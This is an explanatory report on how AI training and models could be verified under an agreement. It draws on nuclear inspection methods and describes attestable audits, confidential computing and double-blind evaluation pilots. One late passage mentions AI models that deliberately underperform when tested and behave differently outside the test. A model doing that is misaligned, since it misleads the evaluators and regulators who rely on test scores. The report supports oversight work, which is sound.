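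Testing whether a chip can resist its owner requires a different experiment, in which a skilled team gets the full design, as many copies of the chip as it wants and perhaps a year to try to extract a key or make the chip sign a false report without leaving visible damage. Baker and colleagues suggest that intelligence agencies might run such tests, or that the American standards agency NIST might organise an international competition. A successful attack would be strong evidence against the chip, but a reported failure would be weaker evidence for it, because an agency that found a way in might keep it secret for later use.

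Large public rewards would partly correct for this. Harack and colleagues propose paying only the first person to report each flaw, and raising the reward with each new version of the design, to encourage quick reporting. If serious attackers tested an unchanged design for several years and reported fewer and fewer flaws, Gloria Z's comparison with open software would be much stronger. But if makers redesigned the security features with every generation of chips, testing would have to start again each time.

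The research effort has been tiny compared with the cost of failure. Baker and colleagues wrote that most of the technical problems on their list had received little or no work as of early 2025. They mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for a related approach that attaches guarantees to hardware, and another expected $2 million to $10 million, announced in 2025, for hardware mechanisms generally. By comparison, replacing one year's GPUs might cost $120 billion.

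A module that passed every test would still have to get into the chips that developers buy. Gloria Z observes that a company earns little extra profit by protecting a product against the most extreme opponents, since its commercial customers mainly fear a dishonest operator. Governments that wanted an on-chip layer would therefore probably have to require the module or pay for it several years before they could rely on the reports it signed.

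## Nuclear inspections: seals, visits and equipment neither side trusts

Arms control inspectors have worked for decades at sites where the government they are checking owns the building and the weapons and has secrets to protect. The two sides have not yet found an electronic device that they both fully trust at such a site, so inspectors also use seals, cameras, repeated visits and simple counting. Inspectors at an AI data centre could use most of these methods.

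Foreign inspectors invited to confirm that a government is dismantling a warhead may not look inside it, because the amount and arrangement of the nuclear material are secret. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear-weapon states to help other countries acquire such weapons, so even a willing host cannot show everything. Persbo and Bjorningstad, writing on disarmament verification, conclude that inspectors must accept some uncertainty, since they may be unable to prove that their judgement of a closed warhead is right.

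### A device that shows only pass or fail

The radioactive material in a warhead gives off gamma rays and neutrons, which indicate what is inside. An ordinary instrument would show an inspector far too much detail, so since around 1990 laboratories have worked on information barriers, which are devices that measure a warhead, compare the result with agreed criteria and show only pass or fail.

Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, explain that both the host and the inspector must be able to trust the device. The host must be sure that it leaks no secret information, whether by design or during a malfunction, and engineers call this check certification. The inspector must be sure that the answer comes from a true measurement and that the host has no hidden switch to change it, which engineers call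 authentication.

Even yes-or-no answers can leak secrets if the inspector chooses the questions. If an inspector could ask whether the plutonium weighs more than any chosen amount, each answer could halve the range of possible weights, and ten answers would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. The two sides therefore have to agree on the criteria beforehand. An AI developer would need the same rule for a test that reveals only whether its model passes.

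Certification and authentication conflict over who may keep and examine the device. The inspector wants to take it apart after the measurement, but the host will not release something that may still hold warhead data. If the host builds and keeps the device, the inspector has little reason to trust it. Glaser, quoted by Princeton Engineering (2019), says that a host who owns the weapon and controls the inspection "can design a machine that always gives you a green light". The protected program that Baker and colleagues propose for testing a secret AI model is also an information barrier, and it runs on chips that the developer owns.

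### The Trilateral Initiative

Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites worldwide, worked on a way to monitor surplus plutonium and uranium from weapons programmes while it was still in classified form. In *The Trilateral Initiative*, Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, describes four levels of ambition, from accepting only unclassified material to following warheads from the moment they leave their missiles. The participants chose to accept classified items without confirming that they came from warheads, because identifying warheads would have raised far greater security concerns.

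They settled on three properties that a device could check. The item had to contain plutonium, it had to have less than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239, as weapons plutonium does, and its mass had to exceed an agreed minimum. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the design. The device had no hard drives, ran its software from read-only memory, and kept secret data only in memory that loses its contents without power. If anyone broke into the device during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cut the power, which erased the data.

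The device had an open mode, in which inspectors could see the raw data from unclassified samples, and a secure mode, which gave only the yes-or-no answers. The measuring equipment received no signal about which mode was on, so inspectors who had seen it work correctly in open mode could expect the same in secure mode. An inspectorate testing AI models could do something similar by running the same test program on models it knows well and on the developer's secret model, with no signal to the program about which model it is testing. The known models would have to be new to the developer, or its code might detect them.

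Secrecy also made faults hard to diagnose. Langner and colleagues report that two American prototypes had intermittent problems in secure mode that did not appear in open mode, and that engineers spent a long time looking for the causes without diagnostic information. They suggest letting only the host read error codes, through a one-way connection. The inspector would then have to rely on the host's explanation of what went wrong. Confidential mode on a GPU creates a similar difficulty because it turns off the performance counters engineers would consult.

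Authentication was the hardest part. Shea writes in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) that the host country would have to manufacture and certify every instrument used on its territory, which ruled out the IAEA's normal methods of authentication. The plan included plutonium samples that would pass and others that would fail, so that inspectors could see the equipment give both results, but the host's security officials had to certify the samples too. Langner and colleagues mention a tool that imitates a detector's electrical pulses, which would let an inspector test the electronics without the host's samples.

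By November 2001 the two states had almost agreed on a model verification agreement. New governments in Washington and Moscow then lost interest, and in 2002 they chose to "call it a success, and walk away", as Shea later put it. Shea and Rockwood write in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the model agreement could still serve as the basis for a new one. The project's working group reported that it had found no technical obstacle, but nobody had yet used the system in an inspection. Scientists demonstrated a prototype in 2009, but ten years later Kütt and Glaser wrote that no device had ever satisfied both host and inspector.

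### Norway plays the nuclear power

In 2007 the United Kingdom and Norway began designing an information barrier together and rehearsing an inspection. In the main exercise, held in Norway in June 2009, the two countries swapped roles so that nobody would learn real weapons secrets (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010). Norway played a nuclear power dismantling a bomb, British specialists played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons, and radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The hosts supplied the inspectors' clothing, notepads and instruments, and their staff made the measurements while the inspectors watched.

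The device showed a green light if the declared material was present and a red one if it was not. Both countries had agreed on the design, and each built a copy from standard commercial parts. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and then examine it closely. Suppose the host brings ten nominally identical modules, and the inspectors choose one at random to use and take the other nine home. A host that has altered one module escapes detection only if the inspectors choose that one to use, a one in ten chance. If the host has altered two or more, the inspectors are certain to take at least one of them home. The host never has to hand over a module that has measured a warhead, and the inspectors can still check for tampering, as long as they can recognise an altered module.

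In the exercise, the inspectors did not actually authenticate the equipment. The device confirmed the cobalt all four times they used it, and both teams reported high confidence despite what they called obvious weaknesses. Covers hid some of the dismantling tools and could have hidden diverted material. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts, so some could take measurements unsupervised. The two governments noticed opportunities for the host to cheat, but doubted that a host would take the risk, because it could not have foreseen these opportunities and they were unlikely to recur. An AI developer would have more opportunity to plan, because inspectors would return to the same rooms repeatedly, and Cankaya points out that the owner can practise on a copy.

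The exercise left open what the two governments call the initialisation problem. A green light and a file of documents were consistent with the object being the declared bomb but could not prove it. Inspectors of AI systems have an advantage here, because a developer can commit to a model's weights and a warhead has no equivalent. But the commitment does not show that the committed model was the one answering customers, so the inspectorate would still have to establish that.

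France and Germany held further exercises in 2019 and 2022. According to Hiroshima for Peace, these simulated a dismantling with no inspectors present. The inspectors had to establish from outside that nobody was diverting nuclear material.

### A processor from the 1970s

Most information barriers have used modern electronics that neither side could fully examine, and one version ran Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser built theirs around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, while a current processor has billions. The chip's designers in the 1970s could hardly have planted a backdoor for a device nobody had yet imagined. Enthusiasts have since photographed the chip and reconstructed its whole circuit, so inspectors would know what it should contain.

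The device compares a warhead with a reference warhead, which inspectors might choose at random from a missile. It counts 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them by energy into twelve groups, and calculates

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

where Tᵢ is the number of gamma rays that the reference gives in group i and Mᵢ is the number measured now. If a group should have 20,000 and the device counts 20,200, that group adds 2 to the total. A count of 22,000 would add 200. The warhead passes if the total stays below an agreed limit, which Kütt and Glaser arbitrarily set at 100 for their trial.

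Kütt and Glaser made 150 measurements of a cobalt source that matched the reference and 150 of the same source with a little caesium added. The scores of the two sets did not overlap, and each measurement took only two or three minutes. This shows that a very simple computer can do the calculation, though the trial involved no warheads. A host could still put a modern imitation inside an old-looking chip, and they plan to look for ways to detect this, such as X-ray microscopy or proof of the chip's age. The reference measurement is secret, so the two sides would also have to store it where neither could misuse it.

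Such a processor could do only a small part of an AI inspection. It runs at one million cycles per second, so even if it read a byte on every cycle, it would need nearly twelve days to read a one-terabyte file of weights. It could compare two short hashes and switch on a light, while faster machines that neither side fully trusts did most of the computation.

### What a seal shows

A seal is supposed to show whether anyone has opened a container since an inspector closed it. It does not keep anyone out. The IAEA uses passive seals, which need no power, on nuclear material, important equipment and its own cameras and instruments. The IAEA's *Small Device, Big Effect* reports that the agency verified more than 17,000 of them in 2021.

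The IAEA's traditional seal is a loop of wire whose ends go into a small copper and brass cap, with unique markings on the inside that the agency records before use. At the next visit the inspector looks for signs of tampering, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to headquarters, where staff compare the markings with the record (IAEA). The COBRA seal uses a bundle of optical fibres instead of a wire. Closing the seal cuts some fibres at random, and light shone through the cable then makes a pattern that inspectors can photograph and compare on the spot (IAEA). To replace the metal seal, the agency has developed one that inspectors can check with a portable reader, and planned to introduce the new seal more widely from 2023 (IAEA).

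In the UK-Norway exercise the hosts supplied the seals, so the inspectors needed a way to detect swaps. They mixed glitter into glue, spread it on each seal and photographed the random pattern. Comparing the photographs worked well, but some seals began to peel off the painted walls, and the inspectors found the vehicles almost impossible to seal. Applying and checking so many seals also took a long time.

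Tests on the seals themselves gave worse results. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* reports that researchers at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, quickly defeated all 79 types they examined using simple methods. Some of these types were already in use for nuclear security. *Efficacy of Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) extended the work to 198 more. Los Alamos gave the average time as four minutes and found that each extra dollar spent on a seal added less than a second. At that rate, one practised person could open and reseal the 125 servers in the earlier example of a forged training record in just over eight hours. The tests are more than twenty years old and do not cover the IAEA's newest seal. The 79-seal study also concluded that small, cheap changes would greatly improve many of the designs.

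An essay published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, suggests why seals that work well domestically may work less well in international inspections. The IAEA's metal seal was first used domestically in the United States. Laboratory staff say they modified such seals before the IAEA adopted them, a claim the essay questions. In a domestic system, the building's owner uses the seal to learn whether a thief has opened a container. Under a treaty, the owner is the suspect, and has a state's resources and months alone with the seal. The use of attestation has changed in the same way, from protecting a cloud customer to checking the hardware's owner.

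### Inspectors at the factory gate

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A factory at Votkinsk in Russia still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one. American inspectors therefore lived beside the factory and checked everything leaving it that was large enough to hold a banned missile, using an X-ray machine to see inside containers. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans stayed for about two decades, first under this treaty and then under a later one. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles with making such agreements politically possible.

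Watching the gate worked because missiles are big. The inspectors could let through any vehicle too small to carry one, and did not need to see the production line. A GPU fits in a rucksack, so guards at a data centre's gate would have to search everyone and everything. Chip factories are even harder to monitor this way. A silicon wafer holds about sixty large AI chips, and factories move wafers in boxes of 25, so one box can hold about 1,500 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,500 finished GPUs would reach the proposed treaty's threshold of 10^24 operations in about eight days.

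Even so, permanent inspectors would help. By counting chips at the factories and through assembly, they would give the inspectorate a list that did not depend on the makers' sales records. Inspectors who lived near a data centre could reach any server within minutes and see deliveries, removals and new cables.

### Seals and visits at a data centre

The site used as an example throughout has 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers. If the inspectorate put one seal on each server and checked them all every month, it would make 15,000 checks a year, nearly as many as the IAEA made worldwide in 2021. Sealing racks of four servers instead would reduce the total to about 3,750. But every repair would then break the seal on three healthy servers as well, and the cables would need openings that a seal cannot cover.

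Seals would help most against attacks that need physical access to the hardware, such as DDRop and TEE.fail, and would make attestation reports signed between inspections easier to trust. Fabricked runs entirely in software, so it would leave a seal untouched. Cankaya does not rely on seals alone against a state and assumes that cameras, sensors or guards also watch the equipment.

Cankaya says inspectors should continuously monitor who enters the building, which devices those people touch, the perimeter, and the wiring of the inspectorate's own sensors. Seals, and the simple analogue parts that neither side can easily turn into a spying device, would need only occasional random checks.

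The inspectorate could also take random servers away to examine in a laboratory. The owner would resist giving up a machine that had held its model, so the best time to take one is before installation, when it contains no secrets. The inspectors could choose from each delivery as the British and Norwegian teams chose modules. If a server was already in use, the owner could keep its disks, and the GPU memory would lose its contents without power, but the owner might still fear that some chip had stored something permanently. It would also hesitate to reinstall a server that a rival had handled. If it refused to take servers back, removing 30 of them would cost $7.2 million in GPUs alone, at $30,000 per GPU.

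### How many servers to examine

The earlier estimate for altered chips also applies to servers. If 1 per cent of servers are altered and the inspectors always recognise an altered one, each random choice has a 99 per cent chance of picking a clean server. With 300 choices, the inspectors therefore have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent, chance of finding at least one altered server.

This formula assumes a very large site. At a site with 1,250 servers, 12 of them altered, examining 300 without repeats raises the chance slightly, to 96 per cent. If 1 per cent of the servers were altered at a site with 12,500, examining 300 would still be enough, but the altered servers would have ten times as much computing power. For a 95 per cent chance of finding only 12 altered servers at the larger site, inspectors would have to examine about 2,760, or 22 per cent of the site, the same share as they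 would need at the smaller one. An agreement therefore has to state whether its limit is a share of each site or a fixed amount of computing.

Shea writes that the Trilateral Initiative treated the sudden loss of about 1 per cent of the monitored material as a possible sign of a strategic change, and based its sample sizes on that figure without formally adopting it. The same share may be too generous for AI, since 1 per cent of a large site could reach the proposed treaty's threshold within months.

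The inspectors do not have to examine all 300 at once. If they examine 30 servers per visit, one visit has about a 25 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 12, and ten visits have about a 95 per cent chance. This works only if the owner cannot restore the servers before the inspectors arrive. Attaching a DDRop board takes a few minutes, and if removing one is as quick, the owner could restore all 12 servers in an hour or two. Inspectors who have to fly in, show their papers and wait for an escort would arrive too late, which is another argument for a permanent team.

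Cankaya, using an idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, states that a covert adversary is deterred from cheating if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from exposure exceeds the expected gain. The table applies this condition to a site where 1 per cent of the servers are altered.

| Servers examined at random | Chance of finding at least one | Cost of exposure needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
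|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26 per cent | 3.8 |
| 69 | 50 per cent | 2.0 |
| 100 | 63 per cent | 1.6 |
| 300 | 95 per cent | 1.05 |
| 460 | 99 per cent | 1.01 |

Examining 460 servers instead of 300 adds hardly any deterrence. If the cheater's loss from exposure would be four times the gain it hoped for, examining 30 is enough. But the loss must exceed the gain however many servers the inspectors examine. The fines calculated earlier for a domestic company were smaller because the company forfeited its hidden run when caught. A state that trains a forbidden model might keep it after being exposed, and if the state expected a decisive advantage over its rival, there might be no sanction large enough to deter it.

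### Innocent faults

Seals fail and machines break without anyone cheating. If 1 per cent of the site's seals came loose by themselves each year, the inspectors would find about 12 failures, as many as the altered servers they are looking for. Treating each one as a violation would wreck the agreement, but ignoring them would give the owner an excuse for every altered server. Cankaya describes both dangers and proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are normal. The two sides would also agree in advance on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure, that ends in a finding of error or malice.

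With 12 failures a year, the inspectors could examine every server behind a failed seal. They would still need a random sample of servers with intact seals, because a skilled cheat would leave the seal looking sound. If failures are independent and average 12 or 13 a year, an honest site would have more than 20 in only about one year in sixty, so a total that high would justify a wider inspection before anyone made an accusation.

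Even a deliberately broken seal does not settle what the equipment's owner intends. In January 2006 Iran openly removed IAEA seals from its enrichment equipment, and within weeks the agency's board voted to report the country to the UN Security Council. The dispute was over what Iran meant to do with the equipment. *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises* traces how the agency's seals came to be used as evidence of what states intend.

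### Tampering without a trace, and refusal

Sampling servers, like sampling chips, works badly if the laboratory misses alterations. If it recognised only one altered server in ten, examining 300 would give a 26 per cent chance of finding one, instead of 95 per cent. If the alteration left no trace, examining all 1,250 would find nothing. A change made in software and undone by a restart may leave no trace, so the inspectorate would need records made while the server was running, such as power readings or network monitoring.

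An owner can also openly shut the inspectors out. In December 2002 North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and disabled its cameras at the Yongbyon nuclear site, then expelled the inspectors. The seals still worked, because other governments knew at once that monitoring had ended and had almost four years to respond before North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

Inspectors would have much less warning at a data centre. The example site's 10,000 GPUs could together perform 10^24 operations in 28 hours, so an owner who refused entry for a weekend might have time to reach a limit set at that level. Reaching a limit of 10^26 would take 116 days. An honest owner may also have to keep inspectors out for a while, for instance during a fire or a break-in, so the two sides would have to agree beforehand how long such a delay could last. With the lower limit, they could hardly allow more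 than a few hours.

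## Attestable audits: testing a model without revealing its weights

A nuclear information barrier protects only the host's secrets, but when an inspectorate tests an AI model, both sides have secrets to protect. The developer needs to protect its weights because it has spent heavily on them, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) adds that companies and governments increasingly treat the security of weights as a matter of national security. The inspectorate has to hide its test questions, or the developer could prepare for them.

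The usual arrangement protects only the developer. An outside evaluator sends its questions through the developer's ordinary online service, where the developer can read them, and relies on a contract that forbids the developer from keeping them. Even an honest developer might accidentally include them in its next round of training. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of the 31 models it examined.

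### The protocol

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test inside a TEE that neither side can look into. The protocol has a developer, an auditor who writes the test, a regulator, and later the users of the model. It works as follows:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the questions. The developer sees neither. The software that will receive and run both sides' files is public, so anyone can rebuild it and work out its measurement.
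2. The TEE starts this software and publishes an attestation report containing the measurement and a fresh public key.
3. The developer checks the report and sends in its encrypted weights, much as a cloud tenant would. The auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
4. The TEE decrypts both and runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area where neither side's code can interfere with the rest of the program. The test produces a single overall score.
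5. The TEE computes one hash of the weights and another of the test, and signs a report that ties both to the score.
6. The TEE publishes the score and the report in a public log and shuts down.

The log then contains two commitments, which stop the developer from claiming the score for a different model and the auditor from saying afterwards that it asked different questions. The score has to be inside the signed part of the report, or someone could pair a genuine signature with a better result.

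The developer has allowed code it cannot read to run on the model's weights, its most valuable file, and its main protection is the small size of the output. A score from 0 to 100 with one decimal place carries about ten bits of information. A one-terabyte file of weights holds eight trillion bits, so a malicious test would need some 800 billion audits to leak the whole file. A test that returns the model's full answers reveals much more, and Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that people can recover parts of a model by querying it.

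### What the prototype cost

Schnabl's group, at the University of Cambridge, built the system on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which use ordinary processors and cannot use a GPU. They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 (quantisation) to fit the model into the available memory. They asked it 500 questions from each of three public tests, covering general knowledge, summarising news articles, and responses to toxic prompts. They then repeated the tests without the TEE and on a GPU.

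| | TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 8 cores | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Dollars per 100,000 tokens | 5.80 | 2.61 | 3.01 | 0.12 |
| Correct answers, general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The TEE slowed the model by only about 10 per cent, but it roughly doubled the price because Amazon's system needs a larger machine. Most of the added time and cost came from running without a GPU. Summaries had a median length of 38 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), so writing 500 of them would take nearly three hours in the TEE and about a minute and a half on the GPU. The paper's headline figure, 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, matches the cost of running on the processor without a TEE. By the prices in the table, the full protocol costs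 about 48 times as much as the GPU.

Compression is a bigger concern for an inspectorate than price. The protocol includes an optional step in which a TEE compresses the model and signs a report linking the hashes of the full and compressed versions. The developer can then have the compressed version tested and sell access to the full one. The signed report proves how the compressed model was made, but not that it performs as well as the full model, which answered 58.9 per cent of the general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 51.4 per cent for the compressed one. A test of the compressed model might therefore miss a dangerous ability that the full model has.

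Confidential GPUs have since made this shortcut less necessary. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), whose company sells the platform used, describe a trial by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. The platform ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs in confidential mode. Confidential mode slowed plain question-and-answer use by 6.7 per cent.

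Pour Demain also wanted to record the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer, which may reveal problems that don't show in the answers. This raised the overhead to 33.4 per cent, mostly because the recording tool has to send the GPU instructions one at a time instead of in a bundle. Confidential mode slows down instructions sent this way, as Asad and Grunseid found on newer chips. An inspectorate could probably accept a test that takes a third longer.

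### Two pilots between organisations

In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, tried such a test with the AI developer Anthropic. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for working on other people's private data, ran the pilot. Its program, PySyft, shows each side a mock version of the other's files, in the same format but with invented contents. A researcher uses the mock files to write the test, and the real files enter the TEE only after both sides have reviewed and approved the code.

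The test was meant to keep the institute's biology questions and Anthropic's model secret, but it used public stand-ins for both. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The test ran in a confidential container on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100.

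The pilot was mainly about how two organisations reach agreement. Preparing, approving and running one small test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call, of which computing took 1 minute and 11 seconds. Participants found that the process exposed too much technical detail, and asked for something like the padlock a browser shows for a secure website. The reviewers could also see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a real test.

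Google DeepMind announced the first test with real secrets on 27 August 2026, in Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, supplied questions that the industry consortium MLCommons had held in reserve and never shown to any model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute supplied its own questions on harmful content. Both tests ran on Google's cloud, AVERI's on a machine with an Intel processor and one H100.

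The pilot involved private code as well as private data. A developer's program for running its model can be a trade secret, but an evaluator who cannot read the program cannot tell whether it copies the test questions out. Trask and Messing's team would let the developer black out parts of the code, provided the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data anywhere. The same rule would let an evaluator hide parts of its test.

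Google did not fully meet this condition. Rewriting its software to use only public functions would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of the code. The attestation report has two further weaknesses. Google's own services sign and check it, and outsiders cannot reproduce the operating system builds because the builds include private signing keys.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers. That holds if Google's uninspected code did not expose them and Google ran its cloud and attestation service honestly. AVERI could reasonably assume this of a company that had volunteered for the test. Trask and Messing's team report no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the procedure and adds nothing to what outsiders know about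 the model's safety.

NIST also plans to use OpenMined's software, in research meant to inform voluntary standards.

### Who owns the machine

According to Trask, Messing and colleagues, the party that starts the TEE gains only the power to switch it off. A developer could use this power to abandon a test that was going badly, or to test several versions of a model and publish only the best score. Publishing the opening report helps, because an abandoned test then leaves an entry in the log without a score.

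This analysis covers a party that rents the machine. Trask, Messing and colleagues say that the guarantees fail if the cloud provider and the chip maker collude, but TEE.fail and DDRop let an owner break them without the maker's help. Schnabl and colleagues had relied on memory encryption to stop physical attacks, and the alternatives they suggest to Amazon's system are the Intel and AMD processors that these two attacks target. Who depends on whose honesty therefore changes with the location of the test:

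| Where the test runs | Whose secrets depend on the owner | Who depends on the owner for a true score |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's machine | The inspectorate's | The inspectorate |
| Inspectorate's machine | The developer's | The developer |
| A cloud that neither side controls | Both sides' | Both sides |
| A site that both sides guard | Neither side's, unless one gets past the other's guards | Neither, on the same condition |

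When the audit runs on the developer's own machine, the developer can load the weights without risk of exposing them, but a dishonest developer could read the questions, forge a passing score, or do both. If the developer must commit to the weights before the questions arrive, it can't train the model on those questions for this test. The inspectorate would use each set of questions only once and treat it as known afterwards. Neither measure helps if the developer can forge the score.

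If the inspectorate owns the machine, it knows what software ran and can check the hash of the weights against the developer's commitment. The developer then risks a theft it could never undo, since a copy of the weights stays useful to whoever has it. It also risks a false failing score, though it could contest one by asking both sides to repeat the test. Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no case in which a developer has handed over readable weights of a leading model just so that an evaluator could keep its questions secret.

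An outside cloud provider resembles the custodians that blockchain networks rely on, and has the same weakness under a treaty, because it usually answers to one of the governments involved. The 2024 pilot used an outside provider, Microsoft, which was neither the developer nor the evaluator. In the Gemini pilot, Google developed the model, provided the cloud and checked the attestation, so the test was much closer to one on the developer's own machine.

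At a jointly guarded site, neither side can attach equipment to the server unobserved. Protecting the secrets and the score then depends mostly on guards and locks, and attestation protects against a single dishonest guard or a mistake. The developer still has to let its weights leave its building, which explains the interest in a sealed room with a separate set of computers for each side.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several makers, so that each party can choose which signature to trust. This makes false results harder to pass off, but it also makes secrets easier to lose because every TEE holds them, as in networks that give many operators the same secret. The inspectorate could limit its loss by giving each TEE different questions, but the developer would have to load the same weights into all of them.

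### From the tested model to the one in use

A trustworthy score is of little use if the developer tests one model and sells another. The developer's commitment to the weights prevents this, provided that somebody other than the developer checks the hash at each stage. For example, the inspectorate receives the hash when training ends, the TEE computes it again during the test, and the servers that answer customers report it for as long as the model is in public use. If all three hashes match, the same weights file was used throughout.

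Schnabl and colleagues designed the last stage, in which each server that answers customers runs in a TEE. The TEE downloads the signed audit result, hashes the weights that the developer loads, and shuts down if the hash does not match the audit result. Every answer comes with a signed record that links the model, the customer's prompt, the answer and the audit score. A customer who receives a harmful answer could take that record to the regulator. The team also suggests that the operator of a self-driving car could prove after an accident that the model driving it had passed its audit.

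The hash of the weights leaves out much of what customers use. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security research institute, distinguishes an AI model, the trained network, from an AI system, which combines the model with other software. System prompts, filters on questions and answers, and access to tools can all change behaviour while the weights stay the same. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service whose published attestation policy lists the approved versions of the model, the system prompt and the software that runs them. An inspectorate would want a similar list in the audit record.

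If a developer publishes a plain hash of a short text such as a system prompt, someone who guessed the text could confirm the guess by hashing it. The developer can avoid this by adding a long random number r, publishing H(r ‖ text), and revealing r only to a party entitled to check the text. A file of weights is too large and irregular to guess, so it doesn't need this protection.

Developers also change models after testing them, and each round of further training or compression gives the model a new hash. The inspectorate would then have to repeat the test or accept a signed record of a permitted change, as in the protocol's compression step. A record may be enough for a small correction, but a developer that could accumulate many small changes under one old score would again be selling an untested model.

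If the last hash in the chain of hourly checkpoints described earlier matches the hash of the tested model, the inspectorate can connect the test score to the declared training data and computing. Someone with an extracted key could forge the chain, so this connection needs the same re-execution of samples.

Even if all three hashes match, the developer may have trained a second, more capable model that it never submitted, which the hashes would not reveal. The tested model may also behave differently outside the test. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform when tested. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR, for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative about other settings.

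### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. In an audit the statement would be: "I know a set of weights whose hash is h, and a model with those weights answers question x with y." The inspectorate learns h, x, y and that the statement is true, but nothing else about the weights. The proof relies on mathematics instead of a signing key in a chip, so it is equally convincing whoever owns the computer, and the attacks on TEEs do not affect it.

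Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large grids of numbers called matrices. Suppose the developer claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Doing the multiplication in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion small multiplications. The inspectorate can instead choose a random column of numbers r and check that

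A × (B × r) = C × r

which takes about 50 million. If C is wrong anywhere, a random r almost always exposes the error.

As it stands, this check requires the inspectorate to see A, B and C, which include the weights. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer first commits to these numbers, and the inspectorate can then check the relation between them without seeing them. The check still takes the inspectorate little computation, but the developer needs much more because it has to commit to every step and prove that the steps fit together. Schnabl and colleagues describe this approach as orders of magnitude slower than running the model.

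In 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove a run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes per question, a test of 500 questions would take about five days. Later systems have probably improved on this, but they are still far from matching confidential GPUs, since the model in Pour Demain's trial was 57 times as large and ran with an overhead of a third.

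Zero-knowledge proofs are slow, and they also protect only the secrets of whoever computes them. The developer runs the model, so an inspectorate using only these proofs would reveal every question it asked to the developer. The developer would therefore have to commit to the weights before seeing the questions, as in a test on its own machine. Hiding both sides' secrets without a trusted chip requires computing on encrypted data, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged too immature for large models.

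Zero-knowledge proofs may be more useful for spot checks after a model goes on sale. A proof would show that a particular answer came from the model with the audited hash. Comparing two answers to the same question would not show this, because models usually generate text partly at random. If the developer could not predict which answers it would have to prove, it would need to run the audited model every time to be safe, but it would have to generate only a few proofs.

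### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting independent evaluators in its offices with roughly the access of an employee, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Later that month the heads of six companies, including Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR, the accord includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices.

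Anthropic has gone further in carrying this out. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports the company's 15 October announcement that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly disagree with them. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

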